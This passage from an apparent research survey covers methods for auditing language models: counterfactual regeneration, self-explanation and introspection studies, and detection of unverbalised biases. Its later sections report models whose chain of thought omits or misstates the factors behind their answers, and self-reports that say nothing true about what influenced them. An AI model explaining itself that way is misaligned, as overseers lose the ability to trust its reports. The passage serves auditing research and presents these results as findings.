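where ℓ_v is the logit and g_v = −ln(−ln V), with V a random number between 0 and 1. Noise of this form has a Gumbel distribution, and nine values in ten fall between −1.1 and 3.0. The rule picks each token with exactly the probability that the model gives it, so the texts are no different in general from those of ordinary sampling.

With noise of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, the example comes out like this:

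| Word | Noise | Logit after "He" | Total | Logit after "She" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| doctor | 0.9 | 0.5 | **1.4** | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| teacher | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The model writes "doctor" after "He" and, with the same random noise, "nurse" after "She". If the auditor repeats this with fresh noise for each pair of sentences, the word changes in 22% of the pairs. Both sentences in a pair share the same noise, so the word would never change if the pronoun stayed the same. The pronoun therefore accounts for every difference.

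"Nurse" never changes to another word in this example because the new pronoun raises its odds against both alternatives. This is an example of counterfactual stability, under which one token can replace another only if the change raises the new token's probability by a larger factor than the original token's. Chatzi and colleagues give a simpler case with two tokens, A and B. If the model picked A when the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, it must pick A again when they are 0.7 and 0.3.

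Storing the noise would take one number for every vocabulary entry at every step, so Chatzi and colleagues instead store the state of the random number generator at each step and recreate the noise when needed. Reusing only the initial random seed isn't enough if the auditor restarts the model partway through a text, because the draws would start again from the beginning and each position would get different noise than it did originally.

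One of their examples is a story that Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote about Captain Lyra, who finds the Golden Isle and loses everything she cares about. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh noise, the new story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original noise, it kept the old wording until the discovery of the island, where Maeve wishes for her lost lover and gets him back. The model's probabilities evidently depend on the name. But a single story can't show whether the model associates "Maeve" with romance or whether a tiny shift in probability happened to change one word and the rest followed from it.

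### Inferring the noise from a finished text

An auditor often has a text without any record of the noise. Many noise values could have produced the same text, but the auditor can draw a set at random from those that fit. Ravfogel and colleagues do this for each token in three steps:

1. Draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution centred on ln(Σe^ℓ), the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits.
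2. Draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution centred on that token's logit, cut off at the winning total.
3. Subtract each token's logit from its total to get its noise.

The result is exact because of two properties that *TACC* (2026), a paper on causal models with categorical outcomes, lists among its preliminaries. The winning total has the same distribution whichever token wins, and a short formula gives Gumbel draws below a ceiling b:

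total = ℓ − ln(e^(−(b − ℓ)) − ln V).

Suppose the original word is "doctor" and every random number V is 0.5. The sum of the exponentials is 5.37, whose logarithm is 1.68, so the winning total is 1.68 + 0.37 = 2.05. The formula gives totals of 0.96 for "nurse" and 0.20 for "teacher". Subtracting each word's original logit from its total gives noise of −0.04 for "nurse", 1.55 for "doctor" and 0.20 for "teacher". Adding this noise to the logits for "She" gives new totals of 1.76 for "nurse", 1.85 for "doctor" and 0.20 for "teacher". The word stays "doctor" because it still has the highest total.

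The noise in the table above also fits the word "doctor", yet it led to "nurse", so the text alone doesn't determine a single counterfactual. Over many draws, the word stays "doctor" 52% of the time and changes to "nurse" 46% of the time and to "teacher" 1% of the time. An auditor who infers the noise should repeat the procedure several times for each text.

The method also works on text that a person wrote, but the result is harder to interpret. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) infer noise from students' writing to produce improved versions that stay close to the original. They point out that a student plans and revises, whereas the method treats the student as a language model writing one token at a time. A pretrained model also assigns low probability to the students' wording, so the noise mostly reflects how the student differs from the model. For auditing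 a model, it is safer to start from text the model wrote.

They also use a quicker way of drawing the noise that avoids computing the sum of exponentials. It always reproduces the original text, but it draws the winning total from a different distribution, so the counterfactuals don't have the probabilities the exact method would give them. This matters little for rewriting essays and more for measuring how often a condition changes the output.

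### Side effects of steering, editing and tuning

The changed condition can also be a change to the model, such as an edit of its weights along a learned gradient direction. Ravfogel and colleagues tested several existing ways of changing a model, using GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, and LLaMA3-8b:

- Knowledge editing with a method called MEMIT rewrites a fact in the weights. One edit to GPT2-XL moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and another moved koalas from Australia to New Zealand.
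- Steering changes the internal representations while the model runs. One version made the representations of men's biographies resemble those of women's in both models, and another encouraged LLaMA3 to be truthful.
- Instruction tuning trains a model further on examples of following instructions. The researchers compared LLaMA3-8b with its published instruction-tuned version.

For each comparison, they gave the original model the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences and let it write up to 25 more tokens. They then inferred the noise and regenerated each text with the changed model. Few of these sentences are about the Louvre, koalas or gender, so a precise change should leave most of them unchanged.

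The researchers measured the edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, relative to length. It was 10% to 15% for the two knowledge edits and higher for the other changes. In a random sample of five texts for each knowledge edit, four were identical before and after. In the fifth text for the koala edit, a moth's home changed from Mexico and Central America to Switzerland and Italy. The researchers could not get knowledge editing to work on LLaMA3, and they tested instruction tuning and the truthfulness steering only on that model, so the ranking partly compares two different models.

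A single small effect can also produce a high edit distance. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text, so its later probabilities change even if the intervention has no further influence. The noise is also tied to token positions, so if the new version has one extra word near the beginning, the noise from the original tenth token now applies to a different point in the sentence. The first token that differs is therefore the cleanest evidence of an effect, because later differences mix the intervention's direct effect with the consequences of earlier changes.

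The researchers also collected 75 texts related to the edited fact, in which GPT2-XL mentioned both Paris and the Louvre, and regenerated them with the edited model. The Louvre was in Rome in 54.6% of the new texts and still in Paris in the rest. The edit therefore had only a limited intended effect, along with its small side effects.

Other details changed along with the city. In the original model's version of one text, a Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in 1308, while in the edited model's version Pope Hadrian founded it in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that such changes are side effects of the edit or result from spurious associations between places and the text around them. The change of founder could also be reasonable, since a museum in Rome would probably have a different founder from one in Paris. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor would have to decide in advance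 which details should depend on the city.

### Changing sex and race in invented census records

Chatzi and colleagues used stored noise to look for social bias. They had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write census records for fictional people, then removed those with zero income, leaving 114. Ministral-8B-Instruct, another open model, produced 158. Each record listed age, sex, citizenship, race, ethnicity, marital status, number of children, occupation, income and education, in that order.

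They then changed one person's sex and regenerated what followed with the original noise in two ways. To measure the total effect on income, they let every attribute after sex change, so a different occupation could lead to a different income. To measure the direct effect, they kept all the attributes between sex and income fixed and regenerated only the income. This doesn't hold education fixed, because the model generates education after income.

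With Llama 3, most men's incomes would have stayed the same or fallen if they had been women, and most women's incomes would have stayed the same or risen if they had been men. The total effect varied more than the direct effect, and the researchers describe both as moderate. The median incomes of men and women in the original records were identical, so comparing only the medians would have shown no difference.

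This demonstrates well how sharing the noise makes an effect easier to see. Chatzi and colleagues also say that the effect can't be identified from the original distributions alone, which is probably true with 114 records. But only age comes before sex in a record, so with thousands of records, comparing men and women of the same age should show much the same total effect, unless the people earlier in the list also made a difference.

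The researchers changed race in the same way. Ministral would have given American Indian and Native Hawaiian people more education if they had belonged to any other race, and would have given Asian Americans less. If the Asian Americans had been Black, their occupations would have shifted from science and engineering towards the humanities. Llama 3 gave qualitatively similar results.

These results show that the models rely on sex and race when they generate a person's income, education and occupation, but not that the correlations are spurious. The task was to write census data, and real census data show differences in income between men and women, so a model that imitated them faithfully would also rely on sex. Relying on sex or race would be much harder to defend in a model that suggests salaries.

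### One set of probabilities, several counterfactuals

The main objection to this approach is that a model's probabilities don't determine its counterfactuals. The Gumbel-max rule is one way to draw a token from given probabilities, and inverse sampling is another. Inverse sampling lays the words end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the word where a single random number lands. After a given pronoun, "nurse" is as frequent under one method as under the other, and so are "doctor" and "teacher", but the two methods can produce different counterfactual versions of the same text.

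The table gives the probability of each word after "She" for a text that said "doctor" after "He":

| Method of drawing | nurse | doctor | teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 46% | 52% | 1% |
| Inverse, in the order nurse, doctor, teacher | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Inverse, in the order doctor, nurse, teacher | 48% | 52% | 0% |
| Inverse, in the order nurse, teacher, doctor | 9% | 52% | 39% |

The probability of "nurse" is 9% or 70% depending on the order of the words on the line, which has no meaning. Testing with fresh samples can't show which row is right, because all four methods give the same results in such tests.

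Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel-max rule partly because, unlike inverse sampling, it doesn't depend on the order in which the words are listed and it satisfies counterfactual stability. Under inverse sampling with the order nurse, doctor, teacher, 36% of the texts that had "teacher" after "He" would have "doctor" after "She", although the change of pronoun makes "doctor" less likely relative to "teacher".

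Their other argument is a theorem based on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 description of choice as a comparison of fixed scores, each with independent random noise added. If a model chooses among more than two tokens this way, with noise from the same distribution for every token, and the resulting probabilities are the softmax of its logits, then the noise must be Gumbel noise. Under Thurstone's description, therefore, only one set of counterfactuals is possible.

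The theorem leaves open whether Thurstone's description is right for a language model, and Ravfogel and colleagues openly appeal to precedent on this point. Precedent from the study of human choices is weak evidence about a computer program. Ravfogel's and McNichols's groups both cite later work that found other rules satisfying counterfactual stability, and cases where stability allows counterfactuals it was meant to exclude. McNichols and colleagues call the Gumbel-max rule a modelling choice rather than a discovered structure, which seems the fairest description.

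Chatzi and colleagues have somewhat stronger grounds for their counterfactuals because they build the rule into the sampler and reuse the noise that produced the text. Their counterfactuals are correct for the system they ran, but a product that samples the same model differently could have different ones.

Some conclusions don't depend on the choice of method. Averaged over many texts from the model, every method in the table raises the share of "nurse" from 50.6% to 72.0%. The average change in income between the original and regenerated records would also be the same with any valid method, given enough records. The share of people whose income stayed the same does depend on the method, as does the edit distance between two versions of a text. An auditor can therefore use shared noise to estimate an average effect from fewer samples without deciding what would have happened in any one case.

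### Meanings in place of tokens

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object to shared token noise for a different reason. In their example, a model playing a text game sees a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Noise that favoured the token "2" in the first scene also favours it in the second, so the method predicts that a model that cautiously hid from the bear would bravely face the lion.

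They propose to carry over the meaning of the choice instead. The procedure starts by assigning the original choice to a class, such as "cautious". It then infers noise for the class rather than for the tokens, and uses this noise to work out how probable each class is in the new situation. Finally, it divides each class's probability among the choices that belong to it:

P′(choice) = Σ P′(class) × P(choice | class),

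where P′ is a counterfactual probability and P(choice | class) comes from the model's ordinary behaviour in the new situation.

Suppose the model would ordinarily pick options 1, 2 and 3 in the lion scene with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and options 1 and 3 are cautious. If having hidden from the bear raises the probability of a cautious choice from 0.5 to 0.8, the probabilities of the three options become 0.32, 0.2 and 0.48. Carrying over the token would have raised the probability of option 2 instead.

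For longer texts, the classes can be professions or emotions. The researchers either train a classifier to recognise them or have a second language model find suitable classes. In one test they applied the gender steering from Ravfogel and colleagues' work to GPT2-XL and regenerated 250 short biographies. In another they changed the last token of Reddit comments and regenerated the continuation. The table shows how often the most probable class after the change differed from the original one:

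| Task and model | Classes | Shared token noise | Abstract method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | professions | 40% | 4% |
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | found by a language model | 38% | 12% |
| Comments, GPT2-XL | emotions | 32% | 2% |
| Comments, GPT2-XL | found by a language model | 54% | 27% |
| Comments, Llama-3.2-1B | emotions | 37% | 5% |
| Comments, Llama-3.2-1B | found by a language model | 67% | 41% |

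The abstract method infers its noise from the original class, so it should preserve that class more often. The figures for token noise are therefore more informative. Compared with fresh randomness, token noise made the original profession more probable in only 59% of the biographies, against 98% for the abstract method. On the comments, where a language model found the classes, token noise made the original class more probable in 48% of cases for GPT2-XL and 47% for Llama-3.2-1B. Shared token noise preserves wording near the start of a text, but evidently little of the meaning.

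An auditor doesn't always want to preserve the meaning. One who suspects that a model ties gender to profession wants to know whether the profession changes. The change rate in the table is a poor guide to this because it counts only changes in the most probable class. Steering could make "nurse" much more probable in many biographies without making it the most probable profession in any of them. Comparing the probabilities of all the professions before and after steering would reveal such shifts. Working with classes still requires someone to choose the classes and a noise model for them.

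### Subtracting the prediction made without the evidence

Some papers use the word "counterfactual" for running a model once with all the evidence and once with the important part removed, then subtracting the second set of scores from the first. The subtraction is meant to remove whatever the model could have guessed without that part. This method involves no random draws and doesn't regenerate any text.

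Suppose we show a model a picture of green bananas and ask what colour they are. Its logits are 3.0 for "yellow" and 2.6 for "green", so it answers "yellow". Without the picture, the logits are 2.0 and 0.5, since most bananas in the training data were yellow. Subtracting these from the logits with the picture leaves 1.0 for "yellow" and 2.1 for "green", so the answer becomes "green".

*Counterfactual VQA* (2020) is an early example of subtraction for questions about pictures. It trains an extra branch of the network that receives only the question, so it isn't a method for auditing an unchanged model. *Extracting or Guessing?* (2022) applies subtraction to a classifier that predicts the order of two events in a text and may guess from the words for the events without using the surrounding passage. It subtracts after training, when the classifier makes its predictions.

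The run without the evidence is useful to an auditor on its own. If a model confidently answers questions about a missing picture, it must be relying on the question. But the subtracted score is a corrected answer, and it does not show what the model would have written under another condition. The correction can also penalize reasonable guesses, such as guessing that a banana in a dark photograph is yellow because most bananas are.

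### Access and training

The methods for regenerating text differ in what the auditor must be able to see or control, and in whether anything needs training:

| Method | Access | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Stored noise (Chatzi and colleagues) | Token probabilities and control of the sampler | None |
| Inferred noise (Ravfogel and colleagues) | The text and the logits for every token | None, apart from any training used to change the model |
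| Rewriting to a target score (McNichols and colleagues) | The text, the logits and the weights | Two rounds of fine-tuning |
| Classes of meaning (Pona and colleagues) | Samples of text | A classifier, or none if a second language model finds the classes |

The fine-tuning in the third row is for the rewriting, and inferring and reusing the noise doesn't require it. McNichols and colleagues tested fine-tuning and noise reuse separately with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on summaries by school students. Without fine-tuning, reusing the noise raised the similarity to the original from 0.31 to 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1. But agreement between the intended and actual scores stayed low, at 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement. After both rounds of fine-tuning, agreement was 0.67 and similarity was 0.39. An auditor of a frozen model would leave out the fine-tuning, because with it the texts would come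 from a different model.

Pona and colleagues' method is the only one of the four that works without logits, which many commercial models don't provide in full. It needs many samples for every text, though, because the auditor has to use them to estimate how often the model would produce each class.

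## Asking the model to explain its own correlations

An auditor who can't see a language model's logits or weights can still ask it to explain an answer. If the model rejects a loan application, the auditor might ask what change to the application would lead it to approve the loan. A reply that names a specific change is a prediction, which the auditor can test by making the change and running the model again.

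### Running the model on its own counterfactual

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, use a test with three steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The researchers choose a different answer and ask the model to revise the question so that its answer becomes the chosen one.
3. The model answers the revised question.

The counterfactual is valid if the third step produces the chosen answer. In one example, a box holds 2 pounds of jelly beans. Someone adds brownies until the weight triples, then 2 more pounds of jelly beans, then gummy worms until the weight doubles. A Llama model with 70 billion weights correctly answered 16 pounds. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The right answer to the revised problem is 22, but the model answered 26. Starting with 3.5 pounds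 would have given 25.

The researchers tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion weights on six datasets. They ran the third step both in a new conversation and in the one containing the first two steps. The table shows how often the counterfactuals were valid.

| Dataset | Task | All seven models, new conversation | Llama-3.3-70B, new conversation | Llama-3.3-70B, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
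| DiscrimEval | yes-or-no decisions about people | 33% to 90% | 90% | 77% |
| FolkTexts | income above or below $50,000 | 0% to 100% | 67% | 99% |
| Financial tweets | sentiment (three labels) | 65% to 88% | 88% | 71% |
| SST2 | sentiment of film reviews (two labels) | 42% to 99% | 94% | 86% |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 0% to 13% | 13% | 61% |
| MNLI | relation between two sentences (three labels) | 23% to 91% | 87% | 69% |

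The 0% on FolkTexts comes from Gemma-2-9B, which almost never produced a counterfactual there. When there are two possible answers, a model answering the revised question at random would match the target half the time, so 67% is a weak result.

A new conversation is the proper test of validity, because the model can simply repeat the target if the earlier steps are still visible. This may explain why Mistral-Small-24B's validity on mathematics was 0% in a new conversation but 86% in the same one. However, keeping the earlier steps visible lowered Llama-3.3-70B's validity on four of the six datasets.

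Dehghanighobadi and colleagues compared larger and smaller models from the same family. With the ordinary prompt and a new conversation, the larger model produced valid counterfactuals more often in 12 of 18 comparisons, the smaller one in five, and one was a tie. They nevertheless remark that smaller models tend to produce valid counterfactuals more often.

They also tried asking the model to identify the parts of the input behind its answer and then change only those. This should have helped if models could reliably identify these parts. It raised Mistral-Small's validity on mathematics from 0% to over 70%, but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's on DiscrimEval from 90% to 47%.

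### Valid changes that explain little

A model can achieve high validity without any information about its own behaviour, because turning a good film review into a bad one only requires information about what bad reviews look like. Gemma-2-27B's counterfactuals for SST2 were valid 99% of the time, but the valid ones differed from the originals by an average of 72% of their length. With that many edits, an auditor can't tell which one changed the model's prediction.

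Suppose the two-feature classifier, which always follows the background, could explain itself by proposing a change to the input that would flip its prediction. If it relied on general knowledge about birds, it would propose flipping the core feature, but that change is invalid because the prediction stays the same. Flipping both features is valid but doesn't show which one mattered. Only flipping the background alone is valid and exposes the spurious correlation.

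General knowledge of the task is least useful when a model relies on a spurious feature, because the model's behaviour then departs from what the task requires.

A useful counterfactual should also be minimal, meaning that no smaller change would alter the answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tests this with small tables of data, such as house features and prices. The researchers first collected the model's prediction for every row, so they knew the smallest change that would alter each prediction. They then asked the model for counterfactuals, with and without an instruction to make the change as small as possible.

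For example, suppose a model rates a man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease, and would rate him as low risk only at 110 or below. The counterfactual "if it were 80" is valid but gives little information about where the boundary lies. "If it were 125" is a smaller change, but the model would still rate him as high risk. Without the instruction to keep changes small, nearly all the counterfactuals from the seven language models in the study were valid, but the changes were much larger than necessary. With it, the changes were usually too small to alter the prediction.

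In their written reasoning, the models did not try to work out how they would answer the revised question, which may explain why their counterfactuals were unreliable. Explicitly telling them to do so barely helped. Self-generated counterfactuals are therefore best treated as a quick way to get ideas for experiments.

### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

A self-explanation would be more valuable if it drew on information that an outside observer can't get, which researchers call privileged access. An accurate self-explanation doesn't prove privileged access, because another model might have given the same explanation after seeing enough examples of the first model's behaviour.

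In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tune one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour, using the same kind and number of examples for both. If the first model predicts itself better than the second does, the examples alone can't account for its advantage.

The questions are about short outputs. For example, the researchers might quote the prompt "Near the summits of Mount" and ask what the second character of the model's reply would be. If the model would write "Fuji", the answer is "u". The model has to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples from six datasets and tested it on six others.

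After training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% when Llama predicted it. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so general ability can't explain the results. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap. GPT-3.5's advantage at predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

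The researchers also checked whether the predicted probabilities were accurate. If a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should give "a" a 70% probability when predicting the second character of its answer. On this task, training Llama to predict itself reduced the average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while the other model's error was still 21.3 points. The training examples contained only the most likely answers, so the self-trained model must have got the remaining probabilities from somewhere other than those examples.

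In a further test, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour, but did not train it to predict the new behaviour. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%.

The researchers suggest that the model simulates its own output internally and then works out the property it was asked about. This would explain why it fails with longer outputs, such as when it has to name the main character of a story it would write. If so, the result is of limited use to an auditor, because to tell whether a feature caused an answer, the model would have to simulate its output both with and without the feature and compare the two. The researchers also found that their models could not detect when their own answers leaned towards an opinion.

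### Causes found in ordinary conversations

Most studies of whether models can report such causes plant a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and remove it to see whether the answer changes. A model might learn to recognise hints without learning anything about other causes of its behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, look for causes that nobody planted. Their method, CHIVE, has four steps:

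1. Run the model under study on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have another language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flag unexpected behaviour and write a yes-or-no question that identifies it in any response.
3. Have the second model edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collect new responses to each version and measure how often the behaviour occurs.
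4. Have a separate judge decide how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

One investigation began with a function that computes

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min,

where "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With the inputs 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range, for instance as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code unchanged, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Names such as "upper" and "lower" also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. This is a spurious correlation in the causal sense. In most code a parameter called "max" is a maximum, but its name has no effect on what the function returns.

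An investigation costs about one or two dollars. Many of the written explanations are probably incomplete, so Karvonen and colleagues don't treat them as established fact and base their tests only on the measured effects of the edits. A claim that an edit matters counts as true if the behaviour's frequency changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by at most 15. Renaming the parameters, for example, changed the frequency by 83 points.

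The researchers first gave these claims to outside models. After reading only the conversation and the proposed edit, Claude Opus 4.8 had an AUC of 0.814 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) on the claims about Gemma. None of three tools that turn a model's internal representations into words or named features improved this result, with AUCs between 0.808 and 0.812. One tool's descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the claims where it did. Here too, a model may encode information without relying on it, so a description of what it represents can leave out which parts affect the answer.

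### What training on these experiments changes

The researchers then trained models to assess the claims about themselves. After one of its own responses, the model read a proposed edit and judged whether it would change the behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims from investigations by Opus, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 claims from its own investigations of itself. The larger model's gains therefore can't come from copying a stronger model.

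Neither model was trained on planted hints, so these hints are a good test of whether the skill transfers. The table shows how often each model predicted that removing the hint would change its answer. Removing it would in fact have changed the answer in half the cases.

| Model | Opinion hint, mattered | Opinion hint, didn't matter | Quiz hint, mattered | Quiz hint, didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
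| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8, judging Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8, judging Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B attributed its answer to the hint almost every time, whether or not the hint had mattered, while Qwen3.5-397B almost never did. An auditor who asked only about hints that had mattered would have concluded that Qwen3-8B was remarkably honest. Asking also about hints that had not mattered shows that its explanations contained no information about whether a hint had affected its answer.

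Training clearly helped, but the trained Qwen3-8B still named more than half of the harmless quiz hints as causes of its answers. On new claims from ordinary conversations, both trained models predicted their own behaviour about as well as Opus, a strong outside model that only read the conversation, with AUCs within 0.03 of its score.

Open-ended explanations would be more useful, because they could reveal a cause the auditor hadn't considered. After training on such explanations, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy at telling whether a hint had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%, but Qwen3-8B did not improve. When other models used the explanations to predict the effects of edits, weak predictors improved and strong ones got worse. The explanations often confidently proposed specific experiments but were wrong about the results.

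It's also unclear how much an auditor needs the model itself to suggest causes. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which an interpretability tool had revealed the cause of an odd behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Opus models and asked for five guesses. In each case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

### Conflicting evidence on privileged access

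Karvonen and colleagues repeated Binder's comparison using their own claims. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then did the same with claims about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model did.

They point to another study that did find an advantage with the same two models, but it used planted hints, and they can't explain the difference. Such advantages may be fragile, or varied tasks may need more training data, because both models must learn how the target usually behaves before any inside information can make a difference. A simpler explanation for the contrast with Binder's results is that predicting the second character of a reply requires simulating one output, whereas predicting the effect of an edit requires simulating two.

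*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a large advantage. Researchers added a new role to Qwen3.6-27B, the observer, which uses the same weights as the ordinary assistant role and answers questions about the assistant. They trained the observer to predict features of the assistant's reply before the assistant produced it. They also trained it to read replies written under a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and answer questions about the behaviour.

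The researchers tested the observer on problems it was not trained on, including whether the assistant had changed an ethical judgement to suit the user and whether irrelevant information about values had shifted a numerical estimate. Both resemble reliance on a spurious feature, and the observer's gains were largest on these two. The table gives the average AUC over all the tests.

| Method | Average AUC |
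|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, but the assistant answers about itself | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained on general examples of honesty | 0.864 |
| More capable outside model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Tool that describes internal representations | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

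The last two models are larger than Qwen3.6-27B and were trained on the same data about it, so the researchers take their low scores as evidence of privileged access. But both did worse than an outside model with no such training, so something other than a lack of inside information must have lowered their scores. The gap between 0.907 and 0.828 is a fairer measure of what the observer adds, and it could come from the training as well as from the shared weights. The experiment also has only one target model and lacks the reverse comparison that Binder and colleagues made, so it can't rule out that Qwen3.6-27B is simply better at this kind of task.

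The researchers acknowledge that the observer may have learned to model the assistant's behaviour from the outside, as any predictor would. The evidence for privileged access is therefore good for simple properties of short outputs but unsettled for the causes of an answer, which an audit for spurious correlations must identify.

All three studies also had to train the models before their reports became useful, which changes the model under audit. After the observer training, even the assistant's answers to direct questions reached an AUC of 0.892 on its own new replies, up from 0.776. The researchers tried to keep the assistant's ordinary behaviour the same but still measured a shift in its responses. An auditor who must leave the model unchanged can train a copy, then test the copy's reports on the original.

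### Describing a change in the weights

Fine-tuning creates a more specific opportunity for self-explanation, because it changes the weights by a definite amount. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train models to describe this change in words. Let W be the original weights and D the change from fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model has weights W + D. The researchers make many such changes for which they already have a correct description. They then train an adapter A, a small add-on to the model, so that

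the model with W + D and adapter A, asked how it has changed, outputs a description of D.

The adapter is the same for every D, so it has to make the model's output depend on the change that is present rather than store one description. The auditor can then attach it to another compatible fine-tuned model whose training data is unavailable, and ask the same question. The fine-tuned weights stay unchanged, which suits an audit of a frozen model.

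Goel and colleagues report accurate descriptions in two proof-of-concept settings, one where fine-tuning had added a hidden behaviour and one where it had added new knowledge. Ideally, an auditor could use their method to learn that a model fine-tuned on medical advice had also picked up a political slant. The method of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues extracts the strongest pattern from the change made by fine-tuning, but the auditor has to work out what the pattern means, so a description in words would complement it.

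However, these settings may be easier than finding a natural spurious correlation. Karvonen and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning often leaves conspicuous traces in a model's internal representations, such as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. Their tools for reading representations had worked in earlier studies of models with planted behaviours, but did not help with natural behaviours. The description also covers only what fine-tuning changed. A link between "nurse" and "she" that was already in W before fine-tuning is not part of D.

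### Influences that the reasoning never mentions

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before their final answer. The chain of thought can omit factors that influenced the model's decision, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) defines an unverbalised bias as a factor that systematically influences a model's answers without appearing as a justification in its chain of thought. Its example is a bias in Claude Sonnet 4's decisions on loan applications.

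Finding such a bias takes two measurements, one of the factor's effect and one of how often the reasoning cites it. Suppose an auditor prepares 1,000 loan applications in two versions that differ only in the applicant's hobby. The model approves 90 applicants only with the first hobby and 30 only with the second, and treats the rest alike. If the hobby had no effect, random variation should produce about as many disagreements in one direction as in the other. The usual test statistic is

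z = (90 − 30)/√(90 + 30) ≈ 5.5,

which is far too large to be chance. If the model's reasoning gives the hobby as a justification in only four cases, the bias is real and almost entirely unverbalised.

The paper automates the search for factors worth testing. Its program groups similar inputs, proposes concepts that might influence the answer, and tests them in stages. It needs only the model's text and no list of suspected biases from the auditor, so it can find features that ordinary input editing might miss because nobody thought to change them.

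A factor that influences a model's decision can be legitimate even if the model's explanation omits it. For example, a model might reject a loan application because of the applicant's large existing debt but mention only their low income. The explanation is incomplete, but debt is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan. A model could also openly cite a bad reason, such as the applicant's hobby.

Karvonen and colleagues also ran CHIVE on models that write out their reasoning. They found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the full chain of thought, and cases where the stated reasoning was misleading. Reading the reasoning can therefore confirm that a model cited a factor, but a factor's absence from the reasoning is not evidence that it had no effect.

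### Feeding an explanation back into a graph network

In the graph version of self-reflection by Cai and colleagues, nobody asks the model anything. The first part of their system gives every connection an importance score from 0 to 1, and the second part classifies the graph with each connection weighted by its score. For another round, the first part scores the weighted graph, and the program multiplies the new scores by the old ones:

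score after round t = score after round t − 1 × new score.

The scores from each round are multiplied, so no score can rise. A connection that gets 0.9 in both rounds ends with 0.81, while one that gets 0.5 in both ends with 0.25. If every connection got the same score in both rounds, the ranking wouldn't change. The ranking can therefore improve only if the first part scores the connections differently after some of them have been weakened.

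The main test uses artificial graphs, each made of a small motif attached to a larger base. The motif alone determines which of three labels is correct. In training, the base matches the motif with probability b, which plants a spurious correlation between the base and the label. In the test graphs the base and motif are independent, so a classifier that relied on the base would be right a third of the time. The table shows results for GIN, a common type of graph network, with one round of scoring and with two. The AUC is the chance that a connection in the motif scores higher than one outside it.

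| Strength of the spurious correlation (b) | Accuracy, one round | Accuracy, two rounds | AUC, one round | AUC, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.7% | 53.4% | 78.5 | 80.3 |
| 0.7 | 49.1% | 47.9% | 74.1 | 79.7 |
| 0.9 | 44.2% | 44.0% | 72.0 | 80.5 |

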